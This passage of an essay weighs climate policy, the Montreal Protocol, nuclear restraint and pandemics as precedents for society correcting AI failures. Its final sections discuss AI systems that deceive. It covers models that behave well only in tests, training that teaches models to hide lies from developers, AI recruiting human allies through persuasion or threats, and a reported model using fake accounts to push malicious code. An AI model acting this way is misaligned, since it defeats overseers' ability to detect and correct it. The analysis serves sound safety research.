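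UNEP and Climate Action Tracker, a research project that rates governments' policies, have both long published warming projections. UNEP estimated that the policies of 2015 would have led to just under 4°C of warming this century, according to Tandon and Keating. Climate Action Tracker had put the figure at 3.6°C, as Niklas Höhne of the NewClimate Institute, one of its partner organisations, recalled ten years later. The current figures come from Joeri Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist and UNEP lead author, and from Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). The CO2 concentration for 2026 is a projection from Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026).

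| Measure | 1992 | 2015 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas emissions, billion tonnes a year | about 37 | about 54 | 58.4 (2025) |
| Carbon dioxide in the air, parts per million | about 356 | about 400 | 427.7 (2026) |
| Warming by 2100 under current policies, UNEP | no estimate | just under 4°C | 2.8°C |
| Warming by 2100 under current policies, Climate Action Tracker | no estimate | 3.6°C | 2.7°C |

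The two rows on warming are not quite comparable. UNEP's 2.8°C is a level the world has a 66% chance of staying below, while Climate Action Tracker gives a middle estimate with a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) also gives a lower starting point, 3 to 3.5°C at the time of the Paris Agreement, which probably refers to countries' pledges, not the policies they had in force. That starting point would make the improvement since 2015 look considerably smaller.

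Emissions may be close to a peak, but nobody can yet be sure. The fall in 2025, about 0.1 billion tonnes, is far smaller than the uncertainty in the total. The Global Carbon Project, whose annual carbon budget covers only carbon dioxide, expects fossil fuel emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026. That is partly because the Iran conflict has affected oil supplies, and the project's lead scientist, Pierre Friedlingstein, warns that a reduction driven partly by a geopolitical shock is not a lasting solution. Carbon dioxide emissions including those from deforestation and fires are still rising, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. But that total has grown by only 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before.

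Much of the slowdown comes from cheaper technology. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from new large solar plants cost about 46 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and 4.4 cents in 2023. Battery packs cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 and $108 in 2025, according to the research firm BloombergNEF. Solar panels have become roughly 20% cheaper each time the total number ever made has doubled, so ten doublings cut the price by about 89%. Germany and a few other countries subsidized some of the early doublings, when solar power was still very expensive, and Chinese manufacturers then greatly expanded production.

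Cheap solar power weakens an incentive to emit that the treaties could not remove. In the earlier example, a firm emits because it earns an extra $60 that way. When clean electricity costs less than coal power, the firm loses that gain and switches without a tax or an international agreement. The Global Carbon Project finds that solar, wind and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand. They do much less to cut emissions from existing coal plants, steel, aircraft and cattle.

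The same approach might work for AI if researchers could make safe systems as cheap and useful as risky ones. Developers would then gain little by taking risks, and agreement between their governments would matter less. But solar panels took decades of mass production to become cheap, and buyers could see at once whether a panel worked. They may not be able to tell a safe AI system from one that only behaves well in tests.

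### American reversals

American policy shows how easily governments can undo the political part of the response. The United States left the Paris Agreement under Donald Trump in 2020, rejoined under Joe Biden in 2021 and left again in January 2026. In 2022 Congress approved hundreds of billions of dollars in support for clean energy, and in 2025 a new Congress ended much of it early. In January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would also leave the 1992 UN climate convention. The following month the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for federal limits on car emissions.

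Tandon and Keating report that UNEP raised its projection for American emissions in 2030 by a billion tonnes in one year, mainly because of policy reversals, though lower projections for China and several other countries outweighed the increase. In UNEP's most optimistic case, where countries keep all their pledges, projected warming rose from 1.9°C in the 2025 report to 2.1°C in 2026. Rogelj attributes this rise mainly to the American reversals. Climate Action Tracker also criticises Canada and New Zealand for rolling back their policies.

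Even so, the reversals have not returned the world to its 2015 path. UNEP projected 2.8°C of warming under current policies in both reports. No president can reverse the fall in solar costs, and China accounts for about half of the emissions that renewable energy and electric vehicles now avoid worldwide. A correction is more durable when it changes what is profitable in many countries than when it depends on one government's support.

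### Failure or slow correction

The response looks like a failure if judged by annual emissions, which are almost 60% higher than in 1992, when governments promised to deal with climate change. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

The temperature goals support the same conclusion. UNEP now considers it impossible to keep warming to 1.5°C, the more ambitious Paris goal, even if a small temporary overshoot is allowed. *Five Facts You Need To Know* (Simmone Shah, 2026) quotes Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the UNEP report: "We've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions and now we're facing the consequences." On the best path still open, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That path would require a 45% cut in emissions by 2035, and current pledges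 would deliver 11 to 15%.

The delay will also be hard to undo. Every five years of emissions at the current level raises peak warming by about 0.1°C. On the best path, people would have to remove roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century. The Global Carbon Project calculates that new removal methods, which exclude planting trees, currently remove less carbon dioxide in a year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes.

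People who see a slow correction use a different measure, the warming that current policies would eventually cause. Höhne says the Paris Agreement "works" on that measure. Climate Analytics' *What has the Paris Agreement done for us?* adds that it is not working nearly fast enough. By Climate Action Tracker's figures, projected warming has fallen a little over half of the way from the 3.6°C expected in 2015 to 2°C. The middle forecast from 2015 is now slightly higher than the top of the current range. Climate Central, an American research group, says current pledges would miss the Paris goals but avoid the far greater dangers of a 4°C world.

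Part of that improvement comes from better forecasts rather than from a response to the warning. Forecasters in 2015 expected fossil fuels to grow more than they have. When UNEP lowered its projections by 0.3°C in 2025, a third of the reduction came from changes in method. The improvement has also been uneven. In Climate Action Tracker's *Historical Progress*, the projection falls by roughly 1°C in the five years after the Paris Agreement and then hardly changes from about 2020.

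A third measure, the gap between pledges and the path to 1.5°C, is currently misleading. UNEP's latest estimate puts the 2035 gap at 16 billion tonnes, but it would have been 25 billion measured against the path UNEP used a year earlier. Rogelj stresses that the smaller gap is not progress. It shrank only because UNEP replaced the old path, which is no longer achievable, with one that allows more warming.

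Projected warming is the most relevant of these measures to the correction premise, because the premise concerns the eventual outcome and allows for a late and expensive recovery. By that measure, the response to climate change is a partial success, and Carlsmith's description of a problem "unsolved, and continuing to escalate" leaves out the most encouraging part of the record. But his conclusion that warnings are sometimes not enough still holds. It took about 25 years from the first broad scientific consensus to the first agreement that lowered the forecasts much, and emissions are still near their highest level more than ten years later. A society that corrected AI failures at this speed would succeed only if it had several decades and the damage remained reversible throughout.

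### Where AI might be easier

Carlsmith grants that harm from AI could be more immediate than harm from greenhouse gases, though it need not be. Immediacy might greatly help society respond. Carbon dioxide emitted today keeps warming the planet for centuries, so most of the people it hurts cannot vote or complain yet.

The delay also weakens the kind of reaction that limited the pandemic. People who stayed at home in March 2020 were safer within days, and deaths fell within weeks. If the world stopped emitting carbon dioxide tomorrow, temperatures would roughly stop rising but would not fall soon. Climate Action Tracker counts more than 50,000 deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026, and no cut in emissions this year would prevent similar deaths next summer. People may not act on harm they can see unless they also have a response that reduces it soon. A company that catches an AI system stealing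 money can switch the system off the same day, if the company still controls it.

Harm from AI may also be more direct and easier to attribute, which would let victims make the responsible company pay. Carbon dioxide from one power plant mixes with everyone else's and does its harm through heatwaves and floods, some of which would have happened anyway. If an AI system empties people's bank accounts, they know what they have lost and probably whom to sue. A company that expected to pay for all $190 of the damage in the earlier example would not take the $60. But a company worth $100 billion cannot pay for $1 trillion of harm, and nobody could collect damages after AI systems had taken power permanently.

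People who deploy a dangerous AI system might be among its victims, and Carlsmith compares them to someone who releases an engineered virus. Emitters, by contrast, generally suffer little from their own emissions, and only much later. This difference should make AI developers more careful than oil companies, but their interests still differ from everyone else's. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, including the executive who decides to release it. The executive accepts about a tenth of the risk of death that Everest climbers take, perhaps for an enormous fortune, while the expected number of deaths in a world of 8 billion people is 8 million.

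Carlsmith adds that some people would knowingly accept such a risk for power, national strength or scientific discovery, as others have risked their lives for them before. Many more might never face so clear a choice, because any single AI release could add very little to the total danger, just as no single power plant causes climate change.

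## The ozone layer and nuclear technology: cases of successful restraint

Like carbon dioxide, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that did most of the damage to the ozone layer, came from useful products, mixed through the whole atmosphere, stayed there for decades and harmed people in every country. Yet governments agreed to halve CFC use thirteen years after the first scientific warning, and have since almost ended it. Commenters on Soares's post named ozone depletion as one of their first examples of a problem that governments had handled better than risky virus research.

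### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Manufacturers liked CFCs because they do not burn, are barely toxic and hardly react with anything. From the 1930s they put them in refrigerators, and later in spray cans and foam. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, pointed out the drawback of such stable gases. Nothing near the ground destroys them, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then attacks ozone, which protects living things from that same ultraviolet light:

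Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so a single atom can destroy around 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

This was still a prediction, as nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. The chemical company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, insisted that the theory was unproven, and its chairman reportedly called it a science fiction tale. American shoppers began avoiding spray cans anyway. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. These governments acted before anyone could show harm, whereas hardly any governments prepared masks and tests for a pandemic before 2020. But the bans covered only the use of CFCs that was easiest to replace. By the early 1980s, growing sales for foam, cooling and cleaning had pushed world production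 back up, and DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes because it no longer expected further regulation.

In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. Nobody had predicted the ozone hole. NASA's satellites had measured the same low values, but the processing software had flagged them as probable errors.

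Two months before the British paper appeared, diplomats had signed a convention in Vienna that committed countries to research and further talks but not to cuts. They adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about whether CFCs or unusual winds had caused the hole. Measurements from flights over Antarctica that month largely settled the question. DuPont had accepted the idea of international limits in 1986, but in March 1988 its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

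The first version of the treaty was too weak to save the ozone layer, and governments strengthened it repeatedly:

| Year and place | What governments agreed |
|---|---|
| 1987, Montreal | Cut the main CFCs to half their 1986 level by the end of the 1990s |
| 1990, London | End CFC production in rich countries by 2000 and pay for poorer countries to follow |
| 1992, Copenhagen | Bring the rich countries' deadline forward to 1996 and start phasing out HCFCs, the first generation of substitutes |
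| 2007, Montreal | Phase out HCFCs ten years sooner |
| 2016, Kigali | Cut HFCs, later substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, by more than 80% over about thirty years |

Unlike the climate agreements, the Montreal Protocol allows a two-thirds vote of its members to speed up cuts to chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds every member without a new round of ratification.

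### Why countries joined

Self-interest explains much of the difference from climate change. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that carrying out the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had made the cuts alone, it would have gained about $1.4 trillion, some 65 times the cost. By contrast, the country in the earlier climate example got back $3.80 for each $60 it gave up.

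Britain and France, whose companies exported CFCs, were slower to accept this, and poorer countries had more urgent concerns than skin cancer. The protocol's trade rules gave them another reason to join. Members may not trade CFCs with outsiders, and the treaty restricts imports of outsiders' products that contain them, such as refrigerators. In the earlier example with 50 identical countries, each gains $56.20 by staying out of a climate treaty. Suppose every member now refuses to trade with outsiders, which costs each outsider $2 per member and costs the members nothing. With 16 members, an outsider loses $32, which is less than it gains by staying out, so nobody else joins. With 29 members it loses $58, so the remaining 21 countries do better by joining. The difficulty is getting from 16 members to 29, which the negotiators in Montreal dealt with by making the protocol take effect only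 once countries responsible for two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

China and India still held out until rich countries promised money. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* reports that the Multilateral Fund, which governments set up in 1990, helps developing countries meet their obligations and has spent more than $4 billion so far. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty, members meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, almost half of it unspent money from earlier years.

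In 1987, companies had promising substitutes for many uses of CFCs but few products ready to sell, so substitutes were less available than accounts of the treaty's success usually suggest. The treaty guaranteed a market for them, and the large producers could expect to earn more from patented substitutes than from CFCs, which anyone could make. Having only a couple of dozen large producers to persuade also helped. The order of events matters for AI because if governments wait for a safe alternative before restricting risky systems, developers may have little reason to produce one.

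### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count, but recovery is slow because CFCs already in the air last for 50 to 100 years. The UN publishes a scientific assessment every four years. The 2022 assessment projected that, if policies stay in place, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. On that projection, the Antarctic ozone layer will recover about 79 years after the treaty was signed, though people often cite the treaty as a quick success. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

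A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in more than two decades. According to WMO (2026), 36.7 million tons of ozone were missing at its worst, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and weather agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps very cold air over Antarctica. It says the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. The longer record shows progress more clearly. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) identify human-made chemicals as the main cause of the hole and describe signs of recovery since countries cut those chemicals.

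Recovery may take longer than the 2022 dates imply. The protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, argue that industrial emissions are now delaying recovery. *Repair delayed* (2026), in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reports research suggesting that these leaks, along with debris from spacecraft, could delay it by up to a decade.

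### The factories that cheated

By 2010 no country was supposed to be making CFC-11, a gas that foam manufacturers had used to make insulation. Its concentration in the air should have fallen a little faster each year as old stocks ran down. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. The simplest explanation was that someone had started making the gas again, raising emissions by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter.

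The concentrations were rising relative to expectations mainly in the northern hemisphere, and the pattern suggested a source in eastern Asia. That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted foam makers in China, and 18 companies admitted that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and his colleagues published measurements from the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which showed that air arriving from eastern China contained more CFC-11 than before 2013. They ran weather models backwards and traced most of the extra gas to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

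China's government disputed the scale of the problem but inspected more than a thousand foam companies, closed illegal plants and prosecuted some of the owners. By 2019, global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level. The cheating had gone unreported for about six years. It ended within two years of being reported, without the other members imposing any formal penalty.

The unexpected CFC-11 emissions did little damage. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, a 2019 modelling study, estimated that they had had almost no effect up to that point. A worse scenario, in which producers had locked about six times as much of the gas into foam as had escaped and took another ten years to stop, delayed recovery by only about two years. The researchers took the episode as proof that the monitoring network can detect very small changes.

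The monitoring network has gaps. Eastern China accounted for only about half of the rise, and there were too few stations elsewhere to trace the rest. Members discussed building more stations at the Kigali meeting in 2026 but could not agree on how to run them. WMO had warned in September that the ability to track the recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Measurements of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that the treaty also controls, already exceed what countries report, and members responded by encouraging one another to share data voluntarily.

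Legal emissions may also do more harm than illegal ones. The protocol does not cover dichloromethane, a common solvent. *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations* estimates that if global emissions of the gas stayed at their 2019 level, Antarctic ozone would recover about five years later than it would without them. That delay is at least as long as the one from the illegal CFC-11.

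CFC-11 was unusually easy to police in one respect, because even if a factory falsifies its records, the gas drifts past instruments in other countries. Policing it still took six years, although anyone can measure the gas. A company that secretly trained a forbidden AI system would release nothing comparable. Inspectors would have to look for purchases of specialised chips or large, unexplained electricity use, and a country could refuse to let them in.

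### Does a ban work only when nobody wants the thing?

A commenter on Soares's post recalled research by Anders Sandberg, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Garfinkel. As the commenter remembered it, Sandberg concluded that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. The examples were chemical weapons, which are not very effective in modern war; CFCs, which companies could replace; and human cloning. This is a second-hand summary, so Sandberg may have put it more carefully.

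Cloning fits the rule well. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning babies, and no verified case has followed. This restraint has held without a binding worldwide treaty or a federal ban in the United States. But there is little demand for cloning, since infertile couples have other ways to have a child, and Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Carlsmith lists cloning among the cases where people held back more than simple incentives would predict, but the incentives to clone were weak to begin with.

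Nuclear weapons, another of his examples, are a harder test. In March 1963, when four countries had tested a bomb, President John F. Kennedy said that there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine. Kennedy was campaigning for a nuclear test ban and describing a danger he hoped to avoid, so part of the gap may come from a pessimistic forecast. Still, historians count about thirty countries that at least explored getting the bomb, including Sweden, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

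One commenter argued on these grounds that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons must have been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. LawrenceC agreed but pointed out that the two superpowers both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and could do so because smaller states depended on them for protection. In the 1970s, for example, the United States pressed South Korea to abandon its programme by threatening to withdraw support. Where pressure failed, some governments used force. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran.

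The rule therefore needs adjusting, because in both cases people gave up a technology when they could get most of what it offered in another way. Manufacturers wanted a refrigerant and did not much care whether it was a CFC. Many governments wanted nuclear weapons, but most of them wanted security more, and an alliance with a nuclear power could provide it. Countries that had no such protection, or did not trust it, were more likely to build nuclear weapons, as Israel, Pakistan and North Korea did.

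Who imposed the restraint also matters for AI. The nuclear powers limited the spread of the bomb but kept about 12,000 warheads themselves, down from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s. If the United States and China agreed to keep the most advanced AI out of other hands, they might well succeed for a time, especially since few companies can make the necessary chips. But the leading developers could continue, and a misaligned system is at least as likely to come from one of them as from a country that is years behind. Such a system could also take power from its owner, which a nuclear weapon cannot do. LawrenceC also thought that AI would be harder to restrain than any of these technologies because it is far more useful than most weapons and makes money, while warheads are expensive to maintain.

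### Grace's case that restraint is common

Two months after Soares's post, Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people concerned about AI had been too quick to dismiss the idea of slowing it down. She rejects the assumption that the world pursues every profitable technology, and lists valuable ones that people have slowed or avoided for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering, genetically modified food and much of medical research. The American government, she notes, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Geneticists organised a pause on some of their early experiments. Countries have barely pursued genetic changes to human embryos, though such changes might make them more competitive and nobody coordinated the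 restraint. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

Grace also doubts that commercial pressure is as strong as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial disease was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She infers from this delay that ordinary obstacles can greatly slow even a technology with obvious value. She criticises the habit of treating any incentive to build AI as overwhelming and any incomplete restriction as worthless.

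Her examples show that restraint is possible, but they are weaker evidence of how likely it is. Her list leaves out the technologies that people rushed into, and she guessed the economic value of several entries. Some of the restraint was also limited. Fracking made the United States the world's largest oil producer while other countries banned it. Delays of that sort are useful if researchers need more time to make AI safe, but less so if one reckless developer is enough to cause the catastrophe.

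The more original part of Grace's argument is that if a misaligned superintelligence would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else, it has no value to them, so nobody has a deep economic reason to build it. She compares this to eating sand, which hardly anyone does, even without a treaty, because people know it would do them no good. She accepts that developers might build such a system by mistake, or might be committed to a wrong view of it. These exceptions cover most of what worries Carlsmith, who expects people to go ahead because they underestimate the danger. The adjusted version of Sandberg's rule likewise implies that a developer would readily give up a dangerous system if a safe one offered the same benefits, but only if the developer could tell the two apart.

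### Nuclear power and the wrong target

Nuclear power is on both Carlsmith's list and Grace's. Many countries wanted it, and several retreated from it after accidents. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima plant in March 2011, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months and the last three in 2023. Japan, which had been getting more than a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power, at one point had no reactors running.

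Accidents explain only part of the retreat from nuclear power. American companies eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, most of them because of rising costs and slower growth in demand. Those orders all predated the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The retreat was also not worldwide. France still gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors, and China is building them quickly. The nuclear share of the world's electricity has fallen from over 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%, but total nuclear output is near a record.

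Where governments did respond strongly, the evidence suggests they often made people less safe. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened if Germany had kept the reactors it closed after Fukushima. They found that coal plants and imported electricity made up most of the lost output. In an early version of their study, they attributed about 1,100 extra deaths a year to the resulting air pollution, and in the published version they put the total cost at €3 to 8 billion a year. According to figures compiled by Our World in Data, coal causes roughly 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, while nuclear power causes about 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima.

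Germany's coal use has fallen a long way since 2011, as defenders of the policy point out, because wind and solar power grew by more than nuclear power shrank. But if the nuclear plants had stayed open, the new wind and solar plants could have replaced coal, and Germany would have closed its coal plants sooner. Some benefits of the closures, such as less radioactive waste, are hard to price. Jarvis and his colleagues concluded that the risk or cost of an accident would have to be far greater than the evidence suggests for the policy's benefits to exceed its costs.

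In Japan the main substitutes for nuclear power were imported gas, coal and oil, which raised electricity prices. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people then heated their homes less, and that at least 1,280 more people died in cold weather between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with just over a quarter of the population. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima, while the evacuation contributed to the deaths of more than 2,000 people, many of them old and ill.

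These governments noticed a danger and acted decisively, at great expense, but mostly moved people from a small risk to a larger one. People found it easy to give up both nuclear power and CFCs because something else could do the job. The replacements for CFCs were much safer for the ozone layer, and when one group of them, HFCs, turned out to warm the climate, governments had a treaty in place to deal with them. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the following year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). No similar arrangement made German officials compare the risks of reactors with those of coal.

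Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a similar mistake with AI, since the obvious lesson of a disaster caused by a weak system would be about weak systems. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that if their imagined terrorist had to trick an AI system into helping with the biological weapon, companies might reply that the trick worked only because the system was too stupid to see through it, so the remedy is a more intelligent one. This argument would be persuasive because the companies would be right about the immediate cause. A government might also impose strict rules on what chatbots can tell people about chemistry but do nothing about the race to build more capable systems.

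The two authors nevertheless take some hope from the possibility of a badly aimed response, citing the invasion of Iraq. Politicians might likewise use a minor disaster caused by a weak AI system to pass a ban on superintelligence that they had prepared in advance.

Germany's nuclear policy followed the same pattern. Around 2000, a government of Social Democrats and Greens adopted a plan to close the country's reactors. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government postponed the closures in late 2010, then largely returned to the earlier timetable within months of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Negotiations that led to the Montreal Protocol were also under way when news of the ozone hole broke. In all three cases, the policy people had already prepared mattered more than what the event showed. This supports the two authors' advice to prepare early, but AI companies and officials who want to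 win a race with China can prepare too, and they start with more money and better access.

A policy that passes because of an unrelated event may also be hard to keep. About 70% of Americans thought that invading Iraq was right in March 2003, but only about 40% did five years later, after soldiers had found none of the weapons that the government had cited as its main reason for invading. A ban on superintelligence would have to last much longer than five years, and voters would eventually learn that the accident that prompted it involved a different kind of system.

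## When the threat itself acts strategically

Factories illegally producing CFC-11 hid from inspectors, and Exxon's advertisements cast doubt on science that its own staff accepted, but the gases themselves behaved the same way whether or not anyone was measuring them. A misaligned AI could both cause harm and hide it.

### Passive, adapting and planning threats

Carbon dioxide is a passive threat. It traps the same amount of heat whether or not anyone is trying to reduce it, and a measure that works this year will work next year. Carlsmith puts most dangerous technology in the same group. Planes, rockets and nuclear plants may be complicated and deadly, he writes, but "they are never actively trying to appear safer than they are". Nuclear contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or escape the clean-up.

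A virus adapts without planning. Each infection produces slightly different copies, and those that happen to escape people's immunity infect more people and become common. The Omicron variant had about 30 changes in the protein that vaccines target. But the virus could not prepare for a vaccine before people used it, or hold back an advantage until hospitals were full. Britain and the United States authorised boosters matched to Omicron about nine months after South Africa reported the variant. Newer strains had largely replaced the original Omicron strain by then, so the boosters were late, but nothing about the virus made them harder to develop.

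A strategic threat predicts how its opponents will respond and changes its behaviour to defeat that response. It can act before a defence exists, or do nothing for years because it expects to get caught. Until recently, only people and their organisations could do this well. Carlsmith considers pathogens and computer viruses more similar to misaligned AI than contamination is, because they copy themselves, but they lack the intelligence that worries him. He thinks computer security is the nearest existing discipline, because its practitioners have to anticipate what an attacker will try.

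Selection alone can produce results that look planned. In 2006 doctors in Sweden found a strain of chlamydia, a sexually transmitted bacterium, that two widely used tests missed because it lacked the piece of DNA they detect. People who carried it tested negative, got no treatment and passed it on, so it became most common in the counties that used those tests. The first clue was that recorded cases in one county had fallen by about a quarter.

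Carlsmith cites a stranger example from a computer simulation. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms reproduced. He measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing in it. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they evolved another way to avoid deletion.

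Those organisms had no plan. AI training also selects for systems that score well on whatever developers measure, so a system could come to behave better in tests than in use even before it could plan to. Developers might respond much as the Swedish counties did to chlamydia, by changing the test. A system that planned its behaviour would be harder to deal with, because it could work out what the new test was for.

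### Warnings that dry up

Carlsmith expects most warning shots to come from weak systems, which are bad at predicting what people will notice. Warnings could therefore become rarer as systems improve, even if nobody has corrected their objectives. Developers who saw fewer incidents might conclude that they had solved the earlier problems, or that those problems had come from a lack of intelligence.

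Garfinkel's hope that gradual progress will give plenty of warning depends heavily on how long the clumsy period of open misbehaviour lasts. A system can give the most useful kind of warning, such as behaving well in tests while planning to seek power afterwards, only if it has some understanding of itself, its developers and the difference between a test and real use. In a footnote, Carlsmith suggests that a system's understanding of why money or computing power would help it is closely related to its understanding of why getting caught would hurt it. If he is right, the clumsy period could be short or never happen, even if AI progress in general is gradual.

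Carlsmith also allows that people may get better at detecting bad behaviour, and a system that behaves well only because it might be caught is still behaving well. Companies and governments already rely on this kind of deterrence with people. But it works only while detection is likely and the punishment matters. Carlsmith imagines systems that cooperate for years after their release, until other misaligned systems have disrupted society so much that cooperating no longer benefits them. People would then face several failures at once, after a long run of good results.

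### Fixes that teach concealment

Carlsmith describes a band-aid, a penalty that leaves a system telling only lies its developers can't detect. It would be hard to distinguish from a real cure. Suppose a system tells 100 lies a week, of which its developers can detect 60. They penalise every lie they find until they find none. If the system has stopped telling those 60, 40 remain. If it has instead learned to disguise 50 of them and stopped telling the other 10, 90 remain. The developers find no lies in either case. Carlsmith adds that training may give the system information about which lies the developers can detect.

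Repairing an AI system can make it harder to check whether the repair worked. Developers who train a system against a test until it passes can no longer learn much from that test, so they need other tests that played no part in the training. Engineers who repair a cracked aircraft wing do not have this problem, because the repair does not affect whether inspectors will see the next crack.

Experts disagree about how serious this is in practice. For *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, drew on 25 interviews with people in companies, government, universities and non-profit groups. The interviewees disagreed about whether models that learn honesty in training will remain honest in real use, and about how much developers can learn from scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave.

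A 2026 dispute shows how hard it can be to tell why a model's behavior improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic, the company that developed Mythos 5, both found it the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because the models recognized the test. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but not if it came from recognizing the test.

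### Human allies

In 2020 Wei Dai replied to Krakovna's essay on the pandemic that AI risk would become politicised. He thought a dangerous AI system could very easily gain human allies who would help prevent an effective response. Krakovna had said that a gradual take-off would be safer if institutions improved. Dai answered that improving them would require major reforms of democratic politics, and that someone would already have made any easy reforms. He was pessimistic before COVID-19, and his forecast of deaths from it proved far too high. The pandemic mainly gave him a more detailed picture of how institutions fail.

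The pandemic shows that politics can weaken a response even when the threat has no strategy. Jacob Wallace and his colleagues studied deaths among registered voters in Ohio and Florida and found that, after all adults could get a vaccine, the excess death rate was 43% higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The virus did nothing to create this political division, but an AI system that was good at persuasion could look for such divisions and widen them.

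Unlike a virus, an AI system could also get people to work for it. Carlsmith lists money, promises, persuasion and threats as ways to do this, and lists political influence separately. AI systems would also have an incentive to appeal to people's ethical concern about how to treat them, whether or not that concern was justified. He expects the concern to be justified in some cases, which makes the problem harder because nobody could safely dismiss every such appeal as manipulation.

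AI systems can acquire defenders without acting strategically. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many users had become attached to. After users protested, it restored the model for paying customers within days. There is no sign that the model planned the protests. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite more protests, so the users delayed its removal by about six months. They had nothing at stake except a product they liked. A company that earned most of its income from a system, or an army that relied on one, would have stronger reasons and more power to defend it.

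Dai's "very easy" still goes further than the evidence. Politicisation creates opponents as well as allies, and people who discovered that an AI system was trying to influence them might turn against it. But a planning system would not need a majority. Climate policy has often stalled because a well-organised minority opposed it, and an AI system, unlike carbon dioxide, could seek out influential supporters.

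### The feedback model with hidden harm

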